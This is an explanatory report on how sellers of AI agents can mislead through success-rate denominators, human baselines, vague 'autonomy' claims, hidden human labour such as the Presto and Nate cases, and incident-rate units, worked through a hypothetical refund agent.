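Intercom reported earlier in 2026 that Fin's average resolution rate was 67% across more than 7,000 teams and had gone up every month. By June the company was advertising 76% across more than 12,000 customers. Fin may well have improved, but the two averages cover different groups of businesses. If the newer customers' questions were easier for Fin to resolve, the average would have risen even if no business saw an improvement. Intercom could show whether Fin improved by also publishing the change among businesses that used it throughout the period.

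### Choosing a baseline

Sellers often compare an agent's success rate with that of humans. The shop's staff used to handle all 10,000 monthly requests and resolved 70% of them. The agent resolves 75% of the requests it attempts, so the developer could advertise that it "outperforms human support teams".

The comparison is wrong because the staff's 70% includes the 2,000 requests that the agent never attempts. Staff resolve 78% (6,240) of the 8,000 requests that the agent does attempt, but only 38% (760) of the other 2,000, which lowers their average. On the same cases, the agent is three percentage points worse than staff, although the advertisement would make it look five points better.

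The most reliable way to find the staff's rate on those cases is to split them at random. For one month, the shop could let its software pick out the 8,000 requests as usual, then randomly send half to the agent and half to staff, and judge both by the same definition of resolved. With 4,000 requests on each side, the 95% margin on the difference would be about ±1.9 points, small enough to detect a three-point gap. With 500 on each side, the margin would be more than five points, too wide to detect that gap. Applying the sorting rule to last year's records would be cheaper, but the goods, customers and policy may have changed since then.

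Staff on the same cases are only one possible baseline, and the right choice depends on the decision the buyer has to make.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on the same requests | Does the agent do this work as well as people? | Staff get harder requests or a stricter definition of success |
| The previous software | Is it worth replacing what the shop already has? | The agent gets credit for easy requests that the old software also resolved |
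| Staff assisted by the agent | Should the agent work alone or prepare cases for people? | The seller never tests the combination |
| Doing nothing | How many problems would have gone away anyway? | The agent gets credit for parcels that turned up the next day |

Sellers probably neglect the previous software more often than any other baseline. If an agent resolves 6,000 requests a month, but the returns form it replaced already settled 4,000 straightforward ones, the agent adds only 2,000. Doing nothing is a harder baseline to measure because few shops would ignore customers to test it. A shop can at least check how many parcels arrived after customers reported them missing.

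A buyer may also care more about the whole service than about the agent. In the shop's case, the agent resolves 6,000 requests and staff resolve 760 of the hard ones, for a total of 6,760. Staff then take on the 2,000 cases that the agent handed over or failed to settle. They need to resolve only 240 of those, or 12%, to match the 7,000 that they resolved alone. The shop could therefore resolve more requests with the agent, even though the agent is worse than its staff. This calculation slightly favors the agent, because some customers whom staff had failed to help would also have come back for a second attempt. A proper comparison would allow second attempts on both sides and count how long customers waited.

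### The people in a human baseline

A phrase such as "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans the seller tested. The staff's 78% could come from experienced employees or from temporary workers in their first week. They might have had four minutes for each request or unlimited time, with or without access to a customer's earlier refunds. Their score also depends on whether they earned a bonus for each closed case, which encourages speed, or had a manager checking their decisions, which encourages accuracy.

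Researchers often leave out these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and 47 of those include a numerical score. Only one report states how much time the people had, and only one gives their screen resolution, which matters because questions about small details are hard to answer on a low-resolution screen. An AI model located the relevant passages, and one of the study's researchers then checked every entry against the source.

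STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues), the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has useful items on human baselines. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

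*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

A comparison can also be unfair to the agent. An employee knows which warehouse is always late and can ask a colleague about an odd case, while the agent has only what its tools provide. When METR (2025) tested agents on real programming tasks, it prepared a working environment for each task, with the supporting software already installed and the same version of the code that the original programmer had started from. METR also considered whether the task descriptions left out things the human programmers had discussed privately, and concluded that the agents could solve the tasks without extra context.

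### Microsoft's diagnostic system and physicians

Microsoft's research on medical diagnosis shows how much the conditions set for a human baseline can matter. Its MAI-DxO system asks for information and orders tests in simulated cases until it settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft published results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

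EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with access to textbooks and online references and 22% without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

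| Comparison | System | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Complex cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

A company could truthfully advertise the system as nearly four times as accurate as physicians, or as 1.7 times as accurate, depending on whether the physicians can look things up. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of an earlier version, reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The system's score is now slightly lower, but the multiple has fallen much more, mainly because Microsoft has added the baseline in which physicians can look things up.

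References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but the system still led by 47, so a lack of references explains only a small part of the gap. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats individual physicians at diagnosing these simulated cases. It does not compare the system with teams of specialists, who would often handle such cases in practice. It also does not test physicians who use the system, the baseline that matters most to a hospital that does not plan to replace its doctors.

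The study also does not measure whether patients get better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. In that design, MAI-DxO and the physicians assess the same real cases, whereas the random split for refunds only makes the two groups of cases similar on average.

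Another *Science* study from 2026, by Brodeur and colleagues, found a smaller gap. As epocrates summarises it, a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and physicians did so in 50.0% to 55.3%. The model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available, such as in early triage. The two studies used different models and cases, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. But physicians' scores across the two range from 22% to 55%, so "better than doctors" is almost meaningless without a description of the cases and conditions.

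### Research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents depend heavily on which tasks are counted. The company reported in November 2026 that agents completed 46% of certain research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that this figure covers only tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%.

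The rate also varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The same agents would have an overall success rate of 52% if a team gave them equal numbers of these two kinds of task, and 63% if 70% of the tasks were monitoring.

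OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase since March does not by itself show how much the agents improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the increase. The agents probably did improve, because the rates at least doubled in both time bands. To show by how much, OpenAI could calculate each month's rate for each type of task, then average those rates using each type's share of tasks in March as its weight.

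Some tasks also have no clear result. OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left uncertain outcomes out of the success rates. If agents succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks, failed at 40 and had uncertain results on 20, the published rate would be 50%, although only 40% were clear successes. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable if the company says how many there were.

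None of these figures compares agents with people. The two to four hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and OpenAI does not report how often its researchers would succeed at the same tasks in that time. The 46% therefore does not show that agents are about half as good as researchers, because researchers do not always succeed either.

Anthropic publishes a figure that looks similar to OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's denominator is its research and development work, whereas OpenAI's is the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The refund agent's 60% of all requests and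 75% of attempts differ in much the same way, so the 26% is no evidence that Anthropic's agents are weaker than OpenAI's.

The outcome being measured deserves as much scrutiny as the denominator. OpenAI's researchers now write more code and run more experiments, but OpenAI acknowledges that code volume is easy to count and hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. The company's computing capacity also grew substantially, which could account for some of the extra experiments. A seller that advertises more code or more refund conversations is reporting activity, and the buyer still needs to find out how much of it led to something useful.

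METR tried to measure progress more directly by comparing Anthropic with its own past. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. A company's past is a convenient baseline, but factors other than AI assistance also change over time, and this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's explanation.

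### Stating the rate and the comparison

The denominator of an advertised success rate should be every request that reached the business, unless the headline names a narrower group. "Resolves 75% of the refund requests it attempts" is acceptable if the seller adds that the agent attempts 80% of all refund requests. Requests with uncertain outcomes should stay in the denominator, or the seller should state how many it removed.

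The developer should publish a rate for each common type of request and the range across its customers, so that a buyer can estimate its own rate. When the developer compares two versions of the agent, it should use the same mix of requests for both.

The seller should define "resolved", including how long it waits before counting a case as resolved, how it treats customers who stop replying, and whether a case can count if staff worked on it. If the definition changes, the seller should publish at least one month's results under both the old and new definitions. It should also report measures of activity, such as conversations handled, separately from measures of outcome.

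A human baseline should use the same cases, time period and definition of success as the agent's results. The disclosure should state who the people were, how long they had and what tools they could use. A developer without such a baseline can say so and omit the comparison, since a success rate alone is less misleading than a comparison with the wrong group.

A fair statement for the invented shop would be: "In one month, the agent attempted 8,000 of the shop's 10,000 refund requests and resolved 6,000. That is 75% of attempts and 60% of all requests. On the requests the agent attempts, the shop's experienced staff resolve 78%. Resolved means the shop's staff did no work on the request and the customer did not return with the same problem within 30 days." The developer might prefer to leave out the 78%, but an agent that is slightly worse than staff can still be a good purchase if it costs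 far less per request.

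## Stating how much the agent does without people

The shop's 60% resolution rate excludes requests that its own staff worked on, but includes those that people outside the shop helped resolve. Suppose the refund agent's developer employs remote reviewers who check some payments before they go out, and that they approved 1,500 of the 6,000 resolved cases. The agent then resolved 4,500 of the shop's 10,000 requests without a person, or 45%, which is half the advertised rate.

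### Five meanings of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" can describe at least five properties of an agent product, and a product can have some of them without the others.

| Property | In the refund agent | What a buyer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| No approval before actions | It pays without asking anyone | Staff may reverse bad payments the next morning |
| No person watching | Nobody follows its work live | A run of wrong payments can go unnoticed |
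| No rescue when it fails | Nobody finishes or repairs its cases | The seller may count repaired cases as the agent's own |
| Long unattended running | It works through the queue overnight | It may be doing trivial work, or be stuck |
| Wide permissions | It can refund any sum to any account | A person may still approve every payment |

Evidence for one of these properties is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Amazon's description of agents that work "for hours or days" is about running time, but an agent could run all night and only draft replies for an employee to send in the morning. An agent with access to a shop's payment account could also ask for approval before every transfer.

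Researchers disagree about what autonomy means. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats the range of actions an agent can take separately, as agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the actions an agent can take as part of its autonomy.

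The term "agent" has no standard definition, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, so the confusion can affect how people supervise these products.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table below applies them to refunds, with a shop employee as the user.

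| Level | User's role | Division of work | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part | The agent checks the delivery while the employee works out the sum |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks how generous to be with a regular customer |
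| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent | The employee approves refunds above a set sum |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read logs and press an emergency off switch | The agent pays and the employee reads the log |

The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on what the agent asks the user. In Feng and colleagues' example of writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks only for confirmation.

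The scale's main strength is that it separates autonomy from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let a weak one act alone. A high level therefore doesn't indicate quality. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which is a weakness when their levels are used in advertising. For the refund agent, the user is arguably the customer, whose role is the same whether or not a remote reviewer approves the payment. A literal reading would therefore give the agent the same level in both cases. The user can also be another AI system, so an agent could be at level 1 with no people involved. A seller that quotes a level should say whose involvement it describes.

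### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, could certify an agent's autonomy level. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and issue a certificate if the results supported the case. The certificate would apply only to a stated model, instructions, tools and working environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these.

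One proposed way to find an agent's level of autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target, and its level depends on how much help it needed.

This procedure could assign a badly wrong autonomy level to an agent that acts alone and performs poorly. Suppose the target is 90% and a refund agent that never asks for help gets 75% right. It fails the unaided round, so the evaluator adds help and assigns a lower level, although nobody will help the agent in a real shop. The test measures the supervision an agent needs to reach the target, but buyers also have to know how much people will supervise it in use.

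The certificate would also set a maximum level of autonomy. That helps a shop worried that an agent will act without permission, but it offers little protection against exaggerated advertising. A service in which people do nearly all the work could truthfully be certified as operating at level 4 or below. A developer needs evidence of a minimum level to support a claim such as "resolves 90% of requests autonomously".

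### The UK regulators' spectrum and code inspection

Four UK regulators, including the Competition and Markets Authority, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that does not set policy, describes a spectrum with five steps:

- A tool does only what the user asks at that moment.
- An assistant plans a few steps and suggests actions, but leaves them to the user.
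- An operator handles a limited workflow from start to finish once the user authorises it.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs approval for high-impact decisions.
- An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues for the idea of levels, but its level names describe the agent instead of the user. As a result, "operator" is the lowest level on Feng's scale but the middle one on the DRCF's, and "collaborator" is second on Feng's but fourth on the DRCF's. A seller that advertised a "collaborator-level agent" without naming the scale could mean either level.

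The two scales also measure different things. The DRCF's scale combines independence with sophistication, such as memory and self-improvement, while a simple agent can reach level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale if its developer gives the user no way to intervene. The refund agent would be an operator on the DRCF's scale, since the examples of that step include agents that open and close help-desk tickets. The DRCF describes its top two steps as still largely theoretical in March 2026.

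Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy from an agent's code, without running it. They graded five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- actions, from conversation only to running any code
- environment, from restricted to full access to the internet and the host computer
- orchestration, meaning whether the developer fixes the sequence of steps or leaves it open
- human involvement, from consulting the user at every step to never doing so
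- observability, from dashboards that users can follow to no logs at all

Three researchers graded the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. In the final grades, eight applications received the highest autonomy grade for actions, and seven received it for human involvement. Before the researchers settled on these grades, their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on actions was 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to review.

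Code inspection is cheap and safe, and it would probably show that a refund agent sends some payments to a review queue, but it would not show how many payments go there or whether the reviewers read them. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it after several searches, and they say the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval. Buyers could rarely inspect the code anyway, because 23 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index are fully closed-source.

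### Products that span several levels

Staufer and colleagues used Feng's levels to rate the products in the AI Agent Index. Most of the ratings are ranges.

| Product or group | Level |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 4–5 |
| Business platforms, while a company designs its agent | 1–2 |
| Business platforms, once the agent is in use | 3–5 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 |
| HubSpot Breeze, during design | 1–3 |
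| HubSpot Breeze, in use with automatic triggers | 5 |

It makes sense to separate setup from operation for business platforms. An employee sets up the agent step by step, choosing what starts it and what it may do. After that, an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody present. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but customers can turn this off for background work.

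These ratings are based on public documents, so they reflect what a product seems to allow, which may differ from how customers use it. Staufer and colleagues also found four products, including HubSpot Breeze, that run autonomously but have no documented way for users to stop them.

A single number cannot describe a product like HubSpot's. Its highest level, 5, would be the right figure for a security team assessing the worst case, but it would mislead a buyer who hopes to save labour, because their agent might spend most of its time waiting for approvals. An average of 3 would be worse, since it could describe an agent that regularly asks for advice, which HubSpot's may never do.

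Permissions add another difficulty. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng's levels with twelve risk scores from 1 to 3, including scores for what the agent may do and whether anyone can undo it. A single 3 makes the whole agent high-risk, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset it. An agent that can carry out payments scores 3 for its authority to act, even if a person approves each payment.

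That is sensible for a refund agent, but the rule is so strict that the final rating is not very informative, and a buyer would learn more from the twelve scores. An agent that deals with the public or has long-term memory also scores 3 on one of the twelve, so most customer-service agents would be high-risk. The framework's average score never changes the result either, because any agent with a score above 1 has already left the low-risk group.

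### Running time and approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best public data on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and individual actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A seller could truthfully say that this agent "works alone for more than 45 minutes", even though a typical turn ends in under a minute.

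Running time is a weak proxy for autonomy, even when a seller gives the median. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns get shorter even though nobody supervises it more closely. Running several agents in parallel also shortens turns. Turns get longer when users set harder tasks, but also when the agent gets stuck. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic examined, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Turn length also depends on the mix of users. Anthropic thinks this may help explain the fall in turn length after January, because the number of users had doubled by mid-February.

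By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. That is plausible, though they may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

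An approval rate alone would therefore have made experienced users look less involved than they were. A seller that reports how often people intervene also has to say whether it counts turns, actions or whole tasks, because the rate depends on the unit. If interruptions were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would mean at least one interruption in 64% of 20-turn sessions, and a rate of 9% would mean at least one in 85% of them.

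A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the individual actions by other companies' agents. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, some people may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see them. The study discloses far more than most sellers publish, but it covers one company's models, mostly in software work, and Anthropic benefits if customers conclude that its agents deserve more freedom.

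### Hidden human work

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It reported in investor filings that the system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. That figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

When Presto began to install its own technology in September 2022, the software turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In January 2023, one executive complained internally that investors had not heard that "AI is doing NONE of the work". A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

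Presto's figure was selective even by the company's own definition. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that its technology handled an average of 85% of orders without help from restaurant staff, and reached 95% only at certain locations. Gizmodo noticed that the company had also changed its marketing from "without any human intervention" to "without any restaurant staff intervention".

Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but did not fine it, partly because of its finances and cooperation. Nasdaq had already delisted its shares. The case concerned what Presto told investors, so it did not decide what a restaurant could have claimed back.

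Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that the app could buy goods online "without human intervention", apart from unusual cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly through his claims about automation. The SEC, which announced a parallel civil case in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), puts the sum at over $42 million.

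Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reported in December that he had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond. The still unproven allegations include that Nate had an internal dashboard showing its automation rate and that Saniger restricted access to it. If so, the company already had the figure investors needed.

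The refund agent's developer could do what Presto did while reporting an accurate number. The agent closed 6,800 of its 8,000 attempts without passing them to the shop's staff, so "85% with no staff intervention" would be literally true, but it would hide the 1,500 approvals by remote reviewers.

A shop has reasons to care who checks its refunds, even when the refunds are right. Human review of large payments is a good idea, and some buyers would pay extra for it. But the reviewers can see customers' data, and they may be too slow in the week after Christmas. The developer might also use fewer reviewers to save money, and the success rate that the shop relied on would then no longer apply.

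### What car marketing shows about names

Carmakers have for years had a standard scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Cihon and colleagues explain that the levels differ in where the system can operate, who is responsible for the driving and how much a person has to oversee it. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over when asked. At level 4 nobody has to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car is not limited to certain conditions.

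A level 2 car and a level 4 car can behave identically for an hour on a motorway, so drivers can't tell from the ride which one they are in. The level numbers also look like quality grades, although a level 4 shuttle may be confined to one slow route. Some companies advertise "level 2+", which is not in the standard.

Product names can lead people to overestimate how much a system does without them. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, asked drivers about the names of five level 2 systems. It found that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any other name.

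In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because both systems needed constant supervision. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive, but in the department's view, a warning that contradicts a product's name does not stop the name from misleading buyers.

An administrative judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing first. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licences. The correction came more than three years after the accusation,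 and by then the misleading names had been in use for years.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers list in advance the terms that businesses may use only for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The government consulted on the list in 2025. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, which should stop companies from avoiding the list by inventing a new term.

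The Act also defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. This definition covers both control and monitoring, two of the properties that sellers of agents tend to conflate.

### Whether to reserve "fully autonomous"

The argument for reserving the phrase "fully autonomous" is that buyers react to names before they read definitions, as the survey about "Autopilot" suggests. A fixed meaning would also spare each buyer from asking about remote workers. But cars need authorisation for a fairly well-defined task, while agents do thousands of different tasks and no authority approves them one by one. A general test of full autonomy for agents would be either too vague to apply or quickly out of date.

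A test could also lead to worse designs, because if the phrase became a mark of quality, developers would have a reason to remove approval steps and discourage agents from asking questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it considers these stops a safety feature. For example, a shop should want the refund agent to ask when an order record makes no sense.

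A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. Sellers could use "fully autonomous", "without human intervention" and similar phrases only for a named task and for cases in which no person, whoever their employer, approved, corrected or completed the work. They would need records of those cases but no certificate. The refund agent's developer could not call the whole product fully autonomous, but it could say that the agent "resolves 45% of refund requests without human intervention", provided nobody was watching those cases live, ready to step in.

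### Disclosing the human involvement

The disclosure should start with each common type of task, because people may be far more involved in some than in others. For example, the remote reviewers might have approved 300 of the refund agent's resolved cases about damaged goods and 1,200 of those about late returns.

| | Damaged goods | Late returns | Sent straight to staff | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
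| Requests | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolved without a person | 3,900 (78%) | 600 (20%) | 0 | 4,500 (45%) |
| Resolved after a remote reviewer's approval | 300 (6%) | 1,200 (40%) | 0 | 1,500 (15%) |
| Left to the shop's staff | 800 (16%) | 1,200 (40%) | 2,000 (100%) | 4,000 (40%) |

If the reviewers and staff take the place of the user, the agent is at level 4 for both damaged goods and late returns, since it involves people only for approval or when it cannot finish. Yet the intervention rate, the share of attempted cases in which a person had to do something, is 22% for damaged goods, 80% for late returns, and 44% across all 8,000 attempts. A buyer should have both the level, which describes how the developer designed the agent to work with people, and the rate, which measures how often it needed them.

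The rate should include repairs made after the agent closes a case, such as those for the 800 requests that came back. The developer should also say whether anyone watches the agent live, even if that person rarely steps in.

The disclosure has to say whether the shop's staff, the developer's employees or a contractor intervenes. For remote reviewers, it should give their location, the customer data they can see, and the share of proposed payments they reject. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve without thinking. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers aren't checking the payments, so the developer should have someone else recheck a sample of the approved ones.

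For the refund agent, a short version could read: "In one month, the agent resolved 45% of the shop's refund requests with no person involved, and another 15% after our remote reviewers approved the payment. The shop's staff dealt with the other 40%. The agent can refund up to £200 per order, only to the original payment card."

The last sentence covers permissions, which the percentages don't reflect. If the developer raised the limit to £2,000, the agent might still resolve 45% of requests without a person, but a single mistake could cost the shop ten times as much.

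## Counting incidents and turning the counts into rates

A payment limit caps the cost of each mistake, but a shop also needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. The success rate doesn't show this, because a refund paid to the wrong person and a request handed to staff lower it by the same amount. The shop needs an incident rate, which is the number of defined harmful events divided by a stated amount of use.

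### Defining an incident and grading its severity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a general definition of an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an AI hazard.

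*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm. This includes near misses, which the OECD classifies as hazards. A developer could therefore truthfully report dozens of incidents under Wei and Heim's definition and none under the OECD's.

Both definitions are too loose for a single product. When the United Nations warned about advanced AI, the OECD's news monitor classified an article about the warnings as a hazard, although no specific harm had occurred. The refund agent's developer should name the events it will count. An incident could be a refund that the shop's policy did not allow, a payment to the wrong person, or the exposure of one customer's data to another. A near miss would be one of these events that a payment limit or other safeguard stopped in time. Wrongly refused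 refunds also harm customers, so the developer should count them separately.

Suppose the shop checks the 24,000 requests the agent attempted over three months and finds six wrong refunds and no exposed data. These figures, like the others for this product, are invented.

| Grade | Definition for the refund agent | Found in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A control blocks a wrong payment before any money leaves | 60 |
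| Minor | A wrong refund of up to £50 | 4 |
| Serious | A wrong refund of more than £50 | 2 |
| Critical | Exposed customer data, or one fault that affects more than ten customers | 0 |

The grades depend on sums of money and numbers of people because reviewers interpret words such as "serious" differently. For MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of the same ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.31 out of 1.

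### Choosing the unit of use

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in miles, hours of work or tool calls, depending on the system. The refund agent's incident rate looks very different with each unit.

| Unit | Use in three months | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted requests | 24,000 | 2.5 wrong refunds per 10,000 |
| Refunds paid | 15,000 | 4 per 10,000 |
| Tool calls | 192,000 | 0.3 per 10,000 |
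| Running time | 800 hours | 7.5 per 1,000 hours |
| Money refunded | £900,000 | £5 wrongly paid per £10,000 |

A seller who wanted the lowest incident rate would divide by tool calls, and could lower the rate further by having the agent take more steps for each request. Dividing by running time would make a faster agent look worse even if its error rate per request were the same. Attempted requests are the best general choice for this product because staff handle requests too, so the shop can compare the agent's rate with theirs. The money figure is more useful for setting a budget for losses.

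### Adding the uncertainty

Six events are so few that luck can change the count a lot. An agent that averages 2.2 wrong refunds per 24,000 requests in the long run has a 2.5% chance of causing six or more in a given three months, and one that averages 13.1 has a 2.5% chance of causing six or fewer. Dividing both averages by 24,000 gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.4 per 10,000 around the measured 2.5, so the shop can't tell whether this agent is better than one with a rate of 4 per 10,000.

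Near misses are more common than wrong refunds, so the shop can measure their rate more precisely. Sixty near misses in 24,000 is a rate of 25 per 10,000, with an interval of about 19 to 32. The shop may therefore notice a problem from a rise in near misses before the count of wrong refunds rises.

An agent that has exposed no data so far may still do so. If it exposes data in a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no exposure in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 24,000 requests, p is about 1.25 per 10,000, so three months without an exposure is still compatible with a rate of one in every 8,000 requests, or about one a month at this shop. A seller that advertises "zero data breaches" after 3,000 requests has ruled out only rates above about 10 per 10,000.

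These calculations assume that errors happen independently. If one faulty instruction caused all six wrong refunds in one afternoon, the shop has really seen a single failure, and its uncertainty is much greater. Pan and colleagues found such clustering in reports from self-driving car tests. Allowing for it widened the margin of error by about 40% for one company and 70% for another. The developer should therefore report both the number of incidents and the number of separate causes.

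### Allowing for errors that nobody finds

The estimate of 2.5 per 10,000 also depends on the reviewers having found every wrong refund. If they found only half, the best estimate doubles to 5 per 10,000 and the interval becomes about 1.8 to 10.9. If they would notice only half of any data exposures, the limit for data exposures also doubles, to 2.5 per 10,000.

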